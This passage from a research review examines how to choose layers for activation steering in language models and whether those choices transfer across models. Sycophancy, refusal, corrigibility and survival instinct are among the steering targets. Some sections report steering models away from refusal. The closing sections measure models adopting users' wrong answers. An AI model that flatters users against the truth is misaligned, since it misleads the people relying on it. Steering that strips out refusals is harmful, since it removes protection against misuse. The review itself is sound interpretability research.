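| Llama 3 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 / 75.4 / 73.4 | 72.8 / 79.7 / 77.0 | 73.8 / 81.4 / 75.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 / 83.8 / 85.8 | 79.7 / 81.7 / 84.1 | 81.3 / 84.9 / 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 / 62.0 / 61.6 | 61.1 / 59.6 / 56.4 | 64.3 / 64.2 / 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 / 85.9 / 85.2 | 85.9 / 85.9 / 85.6 | 85.6 / 86.1 / 85.0 |
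| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 / 83.0 / 82.9 | 82.8 / 82.5 / 81.9 | 83.4 / 83.1 / 81.8 |

LayerNavigator beat randomly chosen layers in 13 of the 15 comparisons, but only by 1.4 percentage points on average. These figures come from researchers with a competing method, who had no incentive to overstate LayerNavigator's performance. Steering three layers instead of two lowered its score in three of the five models, and in the largest model the three-layer score was lower than the score without steering.

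Discriminability alone beat random layers in only 5 of the 15 comparisons. This is hard to reconcile with Hundia and colleagues' results, because D and d′ are closely related. Hundia and colleagues tuned the strength separately at each layer, with α as high as 10, so a well-separated layer that needed stronger steering could still do well. They also excluded the first ten layers, and many of the remaining layers may steer well at the right strength. If so, three random layers from that range might recover much of the gain too, and it would be worth testing this before attributing the gain to d′.

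Nguyen and colleagues' own method, TopoSteer, treats each pair's difference as a point and scores a layer by the length of the shortest network of lines joining all the points, so layers where the pairs differ more from one another score higher. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with the class averages held fixed, more variation between examples raises this score and lowers D. TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 7 of the 15 comparisons, lost 7 and tied 1. A variant that first rescales every difference to length 1 won 10 and lost 4, even though the case for TopoSteer is that the lengths carry useful information.

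The variant's largest gains came on Qwen2.5 3B. For conscientiousness, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.6 per cent, while the variant chose layers 33 to 35, the last three in the model, and reached 84.9 per cent. The two scores favour nearly opposite properties but perform about equally well overall, so it seems unlikely that either measures what makes a layer easy to steer.

They also tried to account for interactions between layers by adding one vector at a time, then recomputing the scores and vectors on the steered model before choosing the next layer. This raised LayerNavigator's average with three layers only slightly, from 78.9 to 79.2 per cent.

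Other methods don't fix the number of layers in advance. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) tests how well each layer's vector classifies the examples used to compute it, and steers at every layer where the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) is above 0.7. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* spreads the steering strength over the layers in a bell curve. This method beat single-layer steering in six of seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on a test of whether models report what they believe. An experimenter still has to choose where the curve peaks and how wide it is.

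### Why two inputs can need different layers

All of these methods use the same layer or layers for every question about a behaviour. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) argues that this is a mistake, and begins by demonstrating it in a small artificial model.

The model's vocabulary has four tokens, and its internal state is a pair of numbers, (a, b). Step 1 looks up the token's pair. Step 2 replaces negative numbers with zero, and step 3 turns the result into token scores. (The paper calls these steps layers and counts them from 1.) The strength of the behaviour depends on a and b after step 2, and the paper's formula simplifies to

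```
u = 2a − 1 + f(b)
```

where f(b) is 0 at b = 0, falls steadily to −3 at b = 4 and stays there until b = 12. It then rises, passing 0 at b = 16 and reaching 3 at b = 20. Building CAA vectors from the paper's mix of positive and negative examples gives (1, −6) at step 1 and (1, 4) at step 2. The table shows u for each token, with and without steering.

| Token | State at step 1 | Unsteered | Steered at step 1 | Steered at step 2 |
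|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −32) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | (0, −8) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |

Steering helps tokens 1 and 3 at step 1 and harms them at step 2, while the reverse is true for tokens 2 and 4. Tokens 1 and 3 start with a negative b. Steering at step 1 makes b more negative, but step 2 then sets it to zero, so only the useful increase in a remains. Steering at step 2 comes after that reset and moves b from 0 to 4, where f is at its lowest. Tokens 2 and 4 start with b = 16. Steering at step 1 lowers their b to 10, which is also in the trough, while steering at step 2 raises it to 20.

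The example proves that the best layer can depend on the input, but it doesn't show how often that happens in real models. The model in the example has no residual stream, since each step overwrites the one before, and the measure of behaviour falls and then rises as b grows. Gadgil and colleagues note that if the measure were linear in the token scores, step 2 would always be best. Their main experiments use a linear measure, the difference between two answers' log probabilities, so any variation they find in those experiments must come from the layers between the steering vector and the output.

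### The best layer for each question, chosen after the fact

Gadgil and colleagues used 13 sets of 1,000 questions on personality, moral and political views, and risks from advanced AI. None tests sycophancy. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and the 40-layer Qwen1.5 14B Chat with CAA at seven strengths (α) from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they fitted a straight line to the difference in log probability between the two answers as α changed, and called its slope the steerability. A slope of 1.26, the average for Llama at a fixed layer, means that raising α by 1 multiplies the odds of the targeted answer by about 3.5.

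They then compared the best fixed layer for each behaviour with the best layer for each question. Choosing the layer separately for each question raised average steerability by 55 per cent in Llama and 86 per cent in Qwen. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama (about 12 per cent of the model's layers) and 6.5 in Qwen (about 16 per cent).

These figures are upper limits, because picking the highest result for each question inflates them, as it does in a sweep. A model gives the same probabilities each time it reads the same prompt, so rerunning it adds no random error, but the slope for a single question also reflects incidental features of the wording and answer order.

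Variation between layers could plausibly account for the whole 55 per cent gain, even if no layer is better on average. As a rough calculation, suppose that all 32 Llama layers have the same average slope, 1.26, and that each layer's slope on a given question varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.33. The highest of the 32 would then average about 0.69 above the mean, which is a gain of 55 per cent. A standard deviation of 0.33 is modest compared with the variation between questions. About a quarter of the questions had no positive slope at the fixed layer, which implies a standard deviation between questions of about 1.8 if the slopes are normally distributed. Neighbouring layers aren't really independent, so the variation between layers would have to be somewhat larger than 0.33 to produce the same gain.

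If the fixed layer were 13 and the best layer were equally likely to be any of the 32, the average distance between them would be about 8 layers. The measured average is 3.8, so the best layers do cluster around the fixed one. However, if the 15 layers centred on the fixed layer were equally good and the top-ranked one were random, the average distance would be 3.7.

### What a trained predictor achieves

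A better test is to predict the best layer for each question before steering, because a predictor can't benefit from chance results on questions it hasn't seen. Gadgil and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this. It takes a numerical summary of the question from an OpenAI embedding model and outputs a layer. For each behaviour, they used 40 per cent of the questions for training, 10 per cent for validation and 50 per cent for the final test.

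| Model and method | Fixed layer | Predicted layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, CAA | 1.26 | 1.50 | 19% |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat, CAA | 1.49 | 1.68 | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, L2S | 2.10 | 2.36 | 13% |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat, L2S | 1.89 | 2.07 | 10% |

With CAA, the predictor achieved about a third of the after-the-fact gain in Llama and a seventh in Qwen. The improvement is larger than the differences between repeated runs, so some of the variation between questions is real. The rest could be chance, or real variation that the predictor couldn't learn from only 400 training questions per behaviour. The paper describes the predictor's accuracy as moderate. On two further sets of questions, about truthfulness and safety, the predictor picked the exact best layer about 45 and 40 per cent of the time, respectively. That is much less impressive if one layer is best for a large share of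 the questions than if the best layers are widely spread.

Another experiment changed the prompts without retraining the predictor. Adding a sentence that told Llama it held the view in question lowered CAA's steerability at the fixed layer to 1.14, but the predicted layers still gave 1.67. With a sentence that told it the opposite, steerability was 1.03 at the fixed layer and 1.17 at the predicted layers. The predictor's advantage grew with the first sentence, whereas it should have shrunk with both if the predictor had learned only quirks of the original wording.

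Learn to Steer (L2S) produces a different vector for each input. In Llama, it reached 2.10 at a fixed layer, compared with 1.50 for CAA with predicted layers. For that model, adapting the vector to the input helped more than adapting the layer.

The evidence on longer answers is weaker. Gadgil and colleagues compared the probabilities of two ready-made answers, which doesn't show what the steered model would write. On the safety questions, CAA had almost no effect on Llama at the fixed layer (steerability of −0.05) but reached 0.86 with predicted layers. For truthfulness, the paper reports the same two CAA averages for both models, 0.715 and 0.830, which may be a copying error.

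Choosing a layer per input also doesn't avoid the sweep. The predictor is trained on the best layer for each training question, and finding that layer means steering the question at every layer. For Llama, 400 questions, 32 layers and six non-zero strengths come to 76,800 steered passes per behaviour. Gadgil and colleagues don't count this as extra computation, because their fixed-layer baseline also needs a sweep. But it is a lot of extra computation compared with a ranking like d′, which shortlists layers without steering.

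Nguyen and colleagues compared TopoSteer, their method using fixed layers, with W2S-Multi, a later method by Nelwan and Wicaksono that chooses several layers for each input. W2S-Multi gave the targeted answer an average probability of 81.3 per cent, against 78.9 for the standard form of TopoSteer, but took nearly twice as long to run. The published results for TopoSteer's rescaled variant average 81.5 per cent over the same models and numbers of layers, so a better choice of fixed layers did as well as choosing them for each input.

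## Does the best layer carry over from one model to another?

An experimenter who finds a good layer in one model can try the same layer number or the same fractional depth in another. Testing whether this works requires using the same method on each model. Separate studies rarely allow this comparison because they differ in their questions, steering strengths and selection rules as well as their models.

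### Seven behaviours in four models

Raj ran one protocol on the four models in the earlier architecture table: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, all instruction-tuned and with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj used the same questions and steering coefficients for every model and chose the layers with the peak-effect rule described earlier. Each model had prompts in its own chat format and steering vectors derived from its own activations. The table gives the chosen layers, with the range of fractional depths in the last column.

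| Model | Sycophancy | Refusal | Hallucination | Corrigibility | Survival instinct | Myopic reward | AI coordination | Depth range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 13 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 0.63–0.70 |

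In the three 32-layer models, the rule selected layer 13 in 15 of 21 cases. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, it selected layer 18 in 5 of 7 cases. The earliest layer selected in Qwen2.5, layer 17, is deeper than any layer selected in the other models.

The differences between behaviours are small and don't carry over from one model to another. The best layer for survival instinct is the earliest in Llama 2 but the latest in Mistral and Qwen2.5. The best layer for sycophancy is three layers after the one for refusal in Llama 3.1, one layer before it in Llama 2, and the same layer in the other two models. Gaps of one layer could easily be selection noise, so the table is much better evidence of differences between models than between behaviours.

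It is unclear why Qwen2.5 differs. Llama 2 and Mistral come from different developers and have different numbers of key-value heads, yet their chosen layers are only 0.7 apart on average, so these differences don't necessarily change the best layer. The differences in depth, stream width and training noted earlier could each explain Qwen2.5's result, as could the way it splits text into tokens.

Steering strength is another possible cause. Raj used the same values of α in every model, but the same α may give a different strength relative to each model's residual stream. If Qwen2.5's steering vectors are short relative to its residual stream in the middle layers, a search that stops at α = 2 will steer too weakly there and favour later layers. Repeating the search at equal relative strengths would test this explanation.

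### How well steering worked at those layers

Steering may still be weak even at the best layer available. The next table shows each model's average gain on held-out questions, across all the combinations of layer and strength that Raj took forward to the final test. The last three columns give the share of these combinations at which the CAA vector did better than about 97.5 per cent of control vectors.

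| Model | Settings | Average gain | Against random vectors of equal length | Against shuffled labels | Against random vectors causing equal disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23 | 0.168 | 96% | 96% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.088 | 91% | 53% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 0.163 | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 0.081 | 100% | 79% | 83% |

The layers chosen for Llama 3.1 are nearly the same as those for Llama 2 and Mistral, but the gain is only about half as large, so steering at a similar depth can have effects of different sizes in different models. The comparison is rough because the limits on capability loss determined the steering strengths, and a model that loses capability at lower strengths will show a smaller gain for that reason alone. In Llama 3.1, the CAA vector also clearly beat the shuffled-label vectors at only 17 of 32 settings.

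The capability results also varied by model. With a limit of 3 percentage points on each of three benchmarks, 12 of Qwen2.5's 14 settings kept their effect and stayed within the limit on new data, compared with 8 of 14 for Mistral. At the 1-point limit the order was different: 4 of Mistral's 5 non-zero settings passed, and none of Llama 2's 3 did. Relaxing the limit from 3 points to 5 raised the number of successes across the four models only from 40 to 43. In Llama 3.1, MMLU, which tests knowledge, most often limited stronger steering. In the other models it was frequently HellaSwag, which tests the ability to choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Experimenters can't assume that a layer and strength copied from one model will harm the same abilities in another.

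Those three benchmarks also missed some of the damage. At the 3-point settings, perplexity on WikiText-2, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6 per cent on average. This damage grew with relative dose in all four models, but the rank correlation between the two was 0.91 in Llama 3.1 and only 0.56 in Llama 2. Relative dose therefore predicts damage better in some models than others.

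In free text, steering shifted sycophancy in both directions but failed for hallucination, as described earlier. Refusal fell between the two. On the judge's scale from 0 to 4, subtracting the vector lowered the average score across the four models from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it also lowered the score slightly, to 2.51. Only Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to finish its answers. It was still writing after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when steered away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. The judge never scored those prompts, so the averages leave them out. Both vectors acted at layer 13. The rule chose the same layer for these behaviours in Llama 2 and Mistral, and every answer from those two models ended normally.

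Raj also built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, then did the reverse, keeping the layer and strength fixed. The vectors had a reliable effect in the intended direction in all four tests on Llama 3.1, three of the four on Qwen2.5, and one each on Llama 2 and Mistral. Llama 2 and Mistral had the largest average gains across all behaviours, but their sycophancy vectors carried over worst to a new subject.

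### Copying a layer from Llama 3.1 to Qwen2.5

Suppose that an experimenter has tuned Llama 3.1 and now wants to steer Qwen2.5 without a new sweep. One option is to keep the layer number. The other is to keep the fractional depth, which means multiplying by 27/31 and rounding to the nearest layer:

```
layer in Qwen2.5 = round( 27 × layer in Llama 3.1 / 31 )
```

The best layer for steering refusal is 13 in Llama 3.1 and 18 in Qwen2.5, so using layer 13 in Qwen2.5 is off by 5 layers. Rescaling 13 for Qwen2.5's depth gives layer 11, which is off by 7.

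| Behaviour | Llama 3.1 | Rescaled | Qwen2.5's own | Miss, same number | Miss, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 16 | 14 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Refusal | 13 | 11 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 11 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Corrigibility | 14 | 12 | 18 | 4 | 6 |
| Survival instinct | 13 | 11 | 19 | 6 | 8 |
| Myopic reward | 12 | 10 | 18 | 6 | 8 |
| AI coordination | 13 | 11 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
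| Average | | | | 4.6 | 6.6 |

Rescaling for depth increases the error because Qwen2.5 has fewer layers than Llama 3.1 but a later best layer, so rescaling moves the prediction earlier when it should move later. Keeping the same number of layers between the steering vector and the output would increase the error further, to an average of 8.6 layers.

Copying each behaviour's best layer from one 32-layer model to another works well, but no better than using layer 13 for every behaviour. Llama 2's best layers are on average 1.1 layers away from Llama 3.1's and 0.7 away from Mistral's. Layer 13 is on average only 0.5 layers away from the best layer across all three models.

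A miss of five layers may or may not matter. Suppose that the gap between adding and subtracting the vector is 0.30 at Qwen2.5's best layer. If the gap at the copied layer is 0.27, the experimenter keeps 90 per cent of the effect and has saved a sweep. If it is 0.06, copying has failed, although the distance is the same. The useful measure of transfer is therefore the share of the effect that survives:

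```
share kept = effect at copied layer / effect at the model's own best layer
```

Raj doesn't report this share. The paper shows the effect at every layer only as a heatmap, without the numbers, and describes the large effects as concentrated in a restricted band of layers in each model. This suggests that copying the best layer from Llama 3.1 to Qwen2.5 would lose a good part of the effect, but we can't tell how much. The heatmap also covers only α = −1 and α = 1, and a layer with a weak effect at those strengths might have a larger one at a higher strength. Testing the eight non-zero coefficients at the copied layer would show how much of the effect remains, and would take little compute.

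### Does Qwen3.5 also prefer late layers?

Late best layers don't seem to be a feature of the whole Qwen family. Hundia and colleagues swept layers 10 to 31 of Qwen3.5 9B, and its best layers on multiple-choice questions all fell between 11 and 18. That sweep requires at least 32 layers, so layer 18 is at a fractional depth of 0.58 or less, while Qwen2.5's band starts at 0.63. On this evidence Qwen3.5 looks like Llama 3.1, whose best layers in the same study also fell between 11 and 18, apart from sycophancy at layer 20.

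The late band therefore does not hold across the Qwen family. It could be specific to Qwen2.5, or partly due to Raj's method. Hundia and colleagues tested strengths up to α = 10, five times Raj's maximum, so they were less likely to steer the middle layers too weakly. They also only added the vectors, while Raj's rule counts steering in both directions. Neither study tested both Qwen models.

Slight evidence suggests that late steering may not be limited to the 7B version of Qwen2.5. In the 3B version, Nguyen and colleagues got their strongest effect on conscientiousness from the last three of its 36 layers, but this result covers only one trait, and they steered the three layers together. Running Raj's protocol on several sizes of Qwen2.5 would be more informative, because they differ in depth but share much of their training.

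### A curvature study of the same models

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, chose layers for three of Raj's four models (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral), and their choices often differed from Raj's. Because a CAA vector pushes some inputs the wrong way, they asked whether particular directions within the vector cause this.

For each behaviour they picked a target token whose appearance at the start of the answer signals the behaviour, such as "I" for refusals that begin "I can't". The loss L(v) is the average negative log probability of that token when the model runs with vector v added. They then computed the matrix of second derivatives of this loss:

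```
H = ∂²L / ∂v²
```

H describes how sharply the loss curves as the vector changes in each direction. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature. Along the sharp directions, where curvature is largest, the later layers turn a small change in the vector into a large change in the token scores, which varies from input to input. Along the flat directions, the effect is smaller but more consistent.

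The paper modifies the CAA vector in two ways. The cleaned vector removes the part that lies along the 15 sharpest directions, typically 1 to 5 per cent of the CAA vector's squared length. The flat vector keeps only the part along the 15 flattest directions, rescaled to the original length. Azizi and colleagues chose the layer where the flat vector had the lowest anti-steer rate, the share of inputs on which the model gave the undesired token a higher probability than the target. They averaged this rate over ten strengths from 0.25 to 5. The table adds fractional depths, assuming that the paper counts layers from 0.

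| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 21 (0.78), rate 0% | 16 (0.52), rate 50% | 15 (0.48), rate 47% |
| Sycophancy | 14 (0.52), rate 50% | 14 (0.45), rate 25% | 19 (0.61), rate 59% |
| Toxicity | 10 (0.37), rate 36% | 20 (0.65), rate 63% | 21 (0.68), rate 66% |
| Refusal | 20 (0.74), rate 71% | 10 (0.32), rate 31% | 8 (0.26), rate 25% |

Of the models compared, Qwen2.5 has the deepest chosen layer for sentiment and refusal but the shallowest for toxicity. Within one model, the layers chosen for different behaviours span 10 to 13 layers, compared with four at most in Raj's results. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the behaviour affects the choice of layer far more here than in Raj's work.

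Much of the disagreement with Raj comes from the layers that Azizi and colleagues left out. They tested three layers for each combination of model and task. The two studies share two behaviours, sycophancy and refusal:

| Model and behaviour | Layers tested for curvature | Chosen | Raj's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, sycophancy | 10, 14, 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 10, 16, 20 | 20 | 18 |
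| Llama 3.1, sycophancy | 10, 14, 16 | 14 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1, refusal | 10, 16, 20 | 10 | 13 |
| Mistral, sycophancy | 19, 20, 21 | 19 | 13 |
| Mistral, refusal | 8, 10, 12 | 8 | 13 |

The three layers available to the curvature method included Raj's only for sycophancy in Llama 3.1, where the method preferred layer 14 to Raj's layer 16. For sycophancy in Mistral, the earliest layer it could choose was 19. The results conflict more clearly for refusal in Mistral, where the method chose layer 8 even though layer 12, next to Raj's 13, was available.

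Refusal is also the fairest comparison between models, since Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 had the same three candidate layers. Qwen2.5 did best at layer 20 and Llama 3.1 at layer 10, which agrees with Raj that later layers work better in Qwen2.5. But even at layer 20, Qwen2.5 favoured the wrong token on 71 per cent of inputs, so none of the three layers worked well for it.

The two studies also measured different things. Raj's sycophancy questions concern opinions, and the vector came from 900 pairs. Azizi and colleagues used 20 pairs and tested whether the model corrects misconceptions, with "Actually" as one of the target tokens. Their unmodified CAA vectors for this task pointed the wrong way in all three models. Azizi and colleagues attribute this to surface features of the text that happen to correlate with the opposite behaviour, a problem that seems more likely with only 20 pairs. As the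 paper defines it, the anti-steer rate also doesn't account for what the model would have done without steering. A vector that raises the target token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 still counts as a failure if the undesired token's probability is 0.5.

The layer chosen in the one-token test did not carry over when the same models wrote full answers. Without steering, Qwen2.5 refused 78 per cent of harmful requests. At layer 10, which had lost to layer 20 in the one-token test, the CAA vector should have strengthened refusal but reduced it to 44 per cent. The cleaned vector raised it to 98 per cent at the same layer, the top of the range for that model. Layer 10 looks like a bad place to steer refusal with the CAA vector, but removing a few per cent of the vector's squared length makes it one of the best. The best layer therefore depends on the vector and the test as well as the model. The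 cleaned vector beat CAA in all 25 such comparisons, across three tasks and the three models.

### The case for a common relative depth

The best support for using the same fractional depth comes from models that differ in size but share most of their training. The Llama 2 sweeps described earlier peaked at roughly 40 per cent of the depth in the 7B, 13B and 70B versions. In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, that is near layer 32. Copying layer 13 from the 7B model would put the vector at only 16 per cent of the depth.

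The best layers in Raj partly agree across models. The median of the 28 chosen depths is 0.42. At equal relative doses, steering one behaviour also had the largest side effects on the others at 0.42, but this result is an average over four models, three of which have their best layers near that depth. Qwen2.5 could still peak later. If it alone peaked at 0.67, with a side effect of 0.036, and the other models were at 0.006 there, the average would be about 0.014, within the range of 0.006 to 0.016 that Raj reports away from 0.42. Steering Qwen2.5 at 0.42 would mean using layer 11, which is on average seven layers away from the layers chosen for it.

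*Steering Awareness* (2025) adds concept vectors about two-thirds of the way through each model, citing earlier work that found the strongest influence on meaning there. In a 32-layer model that is layer 21, about eight layers later than Raj's typical choice. Both choices could be right, since a vector that makes a model talk about a topic may work best at a different depth from one that makes it agree with the user.

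In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) show how hard it is to steer different models at the same relative depth. They asked models to explain everyday tasks while using vectors from sparse autoencoders to steer them towards an unrelated topic, such as cookery during a question about organising closets. They counted how often a model broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer while the steering continued. They planned to steer every model at about 60 per cent of its depth.

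| Model | Layer | Depth as published |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 | 61.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 | 61.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 | 47.8% |

(The paper divides by the number of layers, not by the number of the last layer, so its figures are slightly lower than fractional depths.)

The researchers did not steer two of the models at the target depth. For Gemma 2 27B, autoencoders existed only for layers 10, 22 and 34. The researchers ran the experiment at layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22 because it produced more self-correction. For Llama 3.3 70B, they had an autoencoder for layer 50, which is 62.5 per cent of the way through the model, but added its directions at layer 33 because the results there were better and easier to interpret. They acknowledge that choosing layers after seeing favourable results could introduce bias, though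 they fixed layer 33 before the main experiments on the mechanism.

These choices affect the paper's main comparison. Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself successfully in 3.8 per cent of answers and every other model in less than 1 per cent. It was also steered at the shallowest relative depth, with 46 layers left after the vector, compared with 12 in Llama 3.1 8B. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that earlier steering gives the remaining layers more opportunity to correct the disturbance. They say they can't separate the effects of scale, architecture and training, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of steering depth either. Steering Llama 3.1 8B at about 41 per cent depth, or layer 13, would show how much of the gap comes from depth.

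### State-space and hybrid models

State-space models such as Mamba have no attention and rely on a fixed-size memory, the recurrent state. Mamba uses the current input to decide what to keep in that memory and what to forget. RWKV, another recurrent design, updates its memory with a simplified form of attention. Both still have a residual stream, so researchers can apply CAA without modifying it. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) was an early test of this, and showed that averaged activation differences between paired examples can control the behaviour of Mamba and RWKV too.

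In these models, an experimenter can intervene at each layer in either the residual stream or the recurrent state. A vector added to the residual stream affects the current token directly, but reaches later tokens only through the recurrent states of later layers. A change to the recurrent state directly alters what the layer carries forward. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) tested both on three generations of Mamba and on Nemotron, Nvidia's hybrid of Mamba and attention layers. Its method, which edits the stream and the state together, put the intended word among the model's five most likely outputs in 333 of 335 trials on Mamba-2 and in all 621 trials on Nemotron. A simpler method that exchanges one concept's value for another's succeeded in 114 and 130 trials, respectively.

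In Mamba-3, by contrast, changing only the state produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and changing the state and stream together never did. So even within one line of models, an intervention that works almost every time in one generation can fail completely in the next. A layer number copied between them would be of little use without knowing whether to change the state, the stream or both, and that may not carry over either.

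Some evidence suggests that the layer also matters in state-space models. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) changes only the activation dimensions most sensitive to Delta, which sets how strongly each token updates Mamba's memory. At layer 20 this left accuracy on an instruction-following test intact, while the same strength at other layers clearly reduced it. As in a sweep at constant α, the same strength may have been a different dose at different layers. The test also measured damage rather than control over a behaviour. The method improved benchmark results by an average of 8.27 per cent across seven state-space models, which is stronger evidence for the method than for any particular layer.

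### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer contains a router, a small module that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring few. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activation patching at a middle layer may change which experts later routers select, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the new state from the effect of the new experts. Steering has the same problem, because every router after the layer where the vector is added receives the altered residual stream.

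Routing can change abruptly. Suppose a router picks the two highest-scoring experts, and the second and third score 1.52 and 1.50. A steering vector that narrows the gap by 0.01 doesn't change the choice, but one that reverses their order replaces the second expert with the third. The effect of steering can therefore jump at certain strengths, and the layer that looks best may be the one that triggers a helpful switch several layers later. An experimenter could test this by repeating the steered run with the router's original choices held fixed. *RARE* (2026) proposes a steering method that separates the direct effect of steering from its effect through routing.

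Steering can also target the router itself. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) works only in the middle layers, where it raises the scores of experts that the model uses heavily for English or Chinese while the model is working in another language. It raises the scores more for experts that already scored highly on the current input. A good layer for this method is one where the choice of expert matters, because the method adds no vector to the residual stream. That layer could differ from the one where CAA works best.

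## At what depth does sycophancy arise, and at what depth can it be steered?

A steering sweep shows where adding a vector changes how often a model agrees with its user, but not where the agreement comes from. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the source by tracking the model's preferred answer from layer to layer. They gave seven models from different families four-option MMLU questions, each with a sentence endorsing a wrong option, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models picked the user's option 63.7 per cent of the time on average (range 46.6 to 95.1 per cent).

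A model guessing at random would agree 25 per cent of the time. The average also includes questions the model would have got wrong without seeing an opinion, so it overstates how often an opinion changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

### The layer where the preference turns

Wang and colleagues examined two of the models internally, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They applied the logit lens at each layer to get a score l for each of the four letters, and rescaled it into what they call a decision score:

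```
DS(x) = ( l(x) − lowest l ) / ( highest l − lowest l + ε )
```

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the four letters score 12, 10, 9 and 8, their decision scores are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Scores of 0.12, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08 give the same result, so a layer whose scores barely differ can look as decisive as the final layer. Averaging over many questions reduces this problem because random differences tend to cancel out.

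In Llama, the curves with and without the user's opinion were similar up to about layer 10 and separated between layers 16 and 19. The correct answer pulled ahead when no opinion was given, but when one was, the user's answer pulled ahead and was dominant from about layer 19. "Overridden" is slightly misleading, because the correct answer never had a strong lead when the opinion was present. The opinion seems to stop a preference for the correct answer from forming. In Qwen2.5, the shift to the user's answer came at layer 22. The paper appears to number layers from 1, since it refers to a layer 32 in Llama, which has 32 layers. Numbered from 0, as in this report, the shifts are at layers 18 and 21, or fractional depths of 0.58 and 0.78.

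Wang and colleagues also compared the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, again decoded with the logit lens. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

```
D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )
```

The divergence between P, the distribution without the opinion, and Q, the distribution with it, stayed negligible until about layer 23 in Llama and then rose sharply. The researchers conclude that sycophancy arises in two stages, first as a shift in the preferred answer and then as a deeper change in the model's representations.

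The delay could also come from the difference between the two measures. Suppose that at a middle layer the lens gives the correct letter a probability of 0.0006 and the user's letter 0.0004, and that the user's opinion swaps these probabilities. The decision scores of the two letters also swap, but the divergence is only 0.00008. The same swap at the output, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, gives a divergence of 0.08, a thousand times larger. A single early change in preference would therefore appear in the decision scores several layers before it appeared in the divergence.

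A more reliable method, the tuned lens, also shows a late shift in Qwen2.5. It learns a correction for each layer so that the decoded prediction matches the final one as closely as possible. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used it to track the score of the answer the model gives without any bias minus the score of the biased answer. On unbiased prompts, this difference stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and then climbed steeply. When the prompt contained a biased suggestion, the last layer already favoured the suggested answer at the first output token. Because the tuned lens learns to anticipate the final answer, it should if anything show a preference too early, which makes a late reading more convincing.

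This describes a model that answers immediately. Feng and colleagues also had Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 9B reason step by step, then divided the reasoning into ten equal segments and measured the preference at each. The preference shifted during the reasoning, so the prompt had not fixed it. The effect on the final answer was often large. The figures below show how often each model adopted a user's wrong suggestion on questions it had answered correctly without a suggestion.

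| Model | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% |

Claude, whose internal states are not public, became more sycophantic with reasoning. So for a model that reasons before it answers, the position in the text at which the preference changes matters as well as the layer.

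### Why patching at the last layer says little

To test whether these states affect the answer, Wang and colleagues used activation patching. Copying the state from a run without the opinion into a run with it reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36 per cent. Copying in the other direction raised sycophancy on the plain questions to 47 per cent. They take this as confirmation that late-layer representations cause sycophancy.

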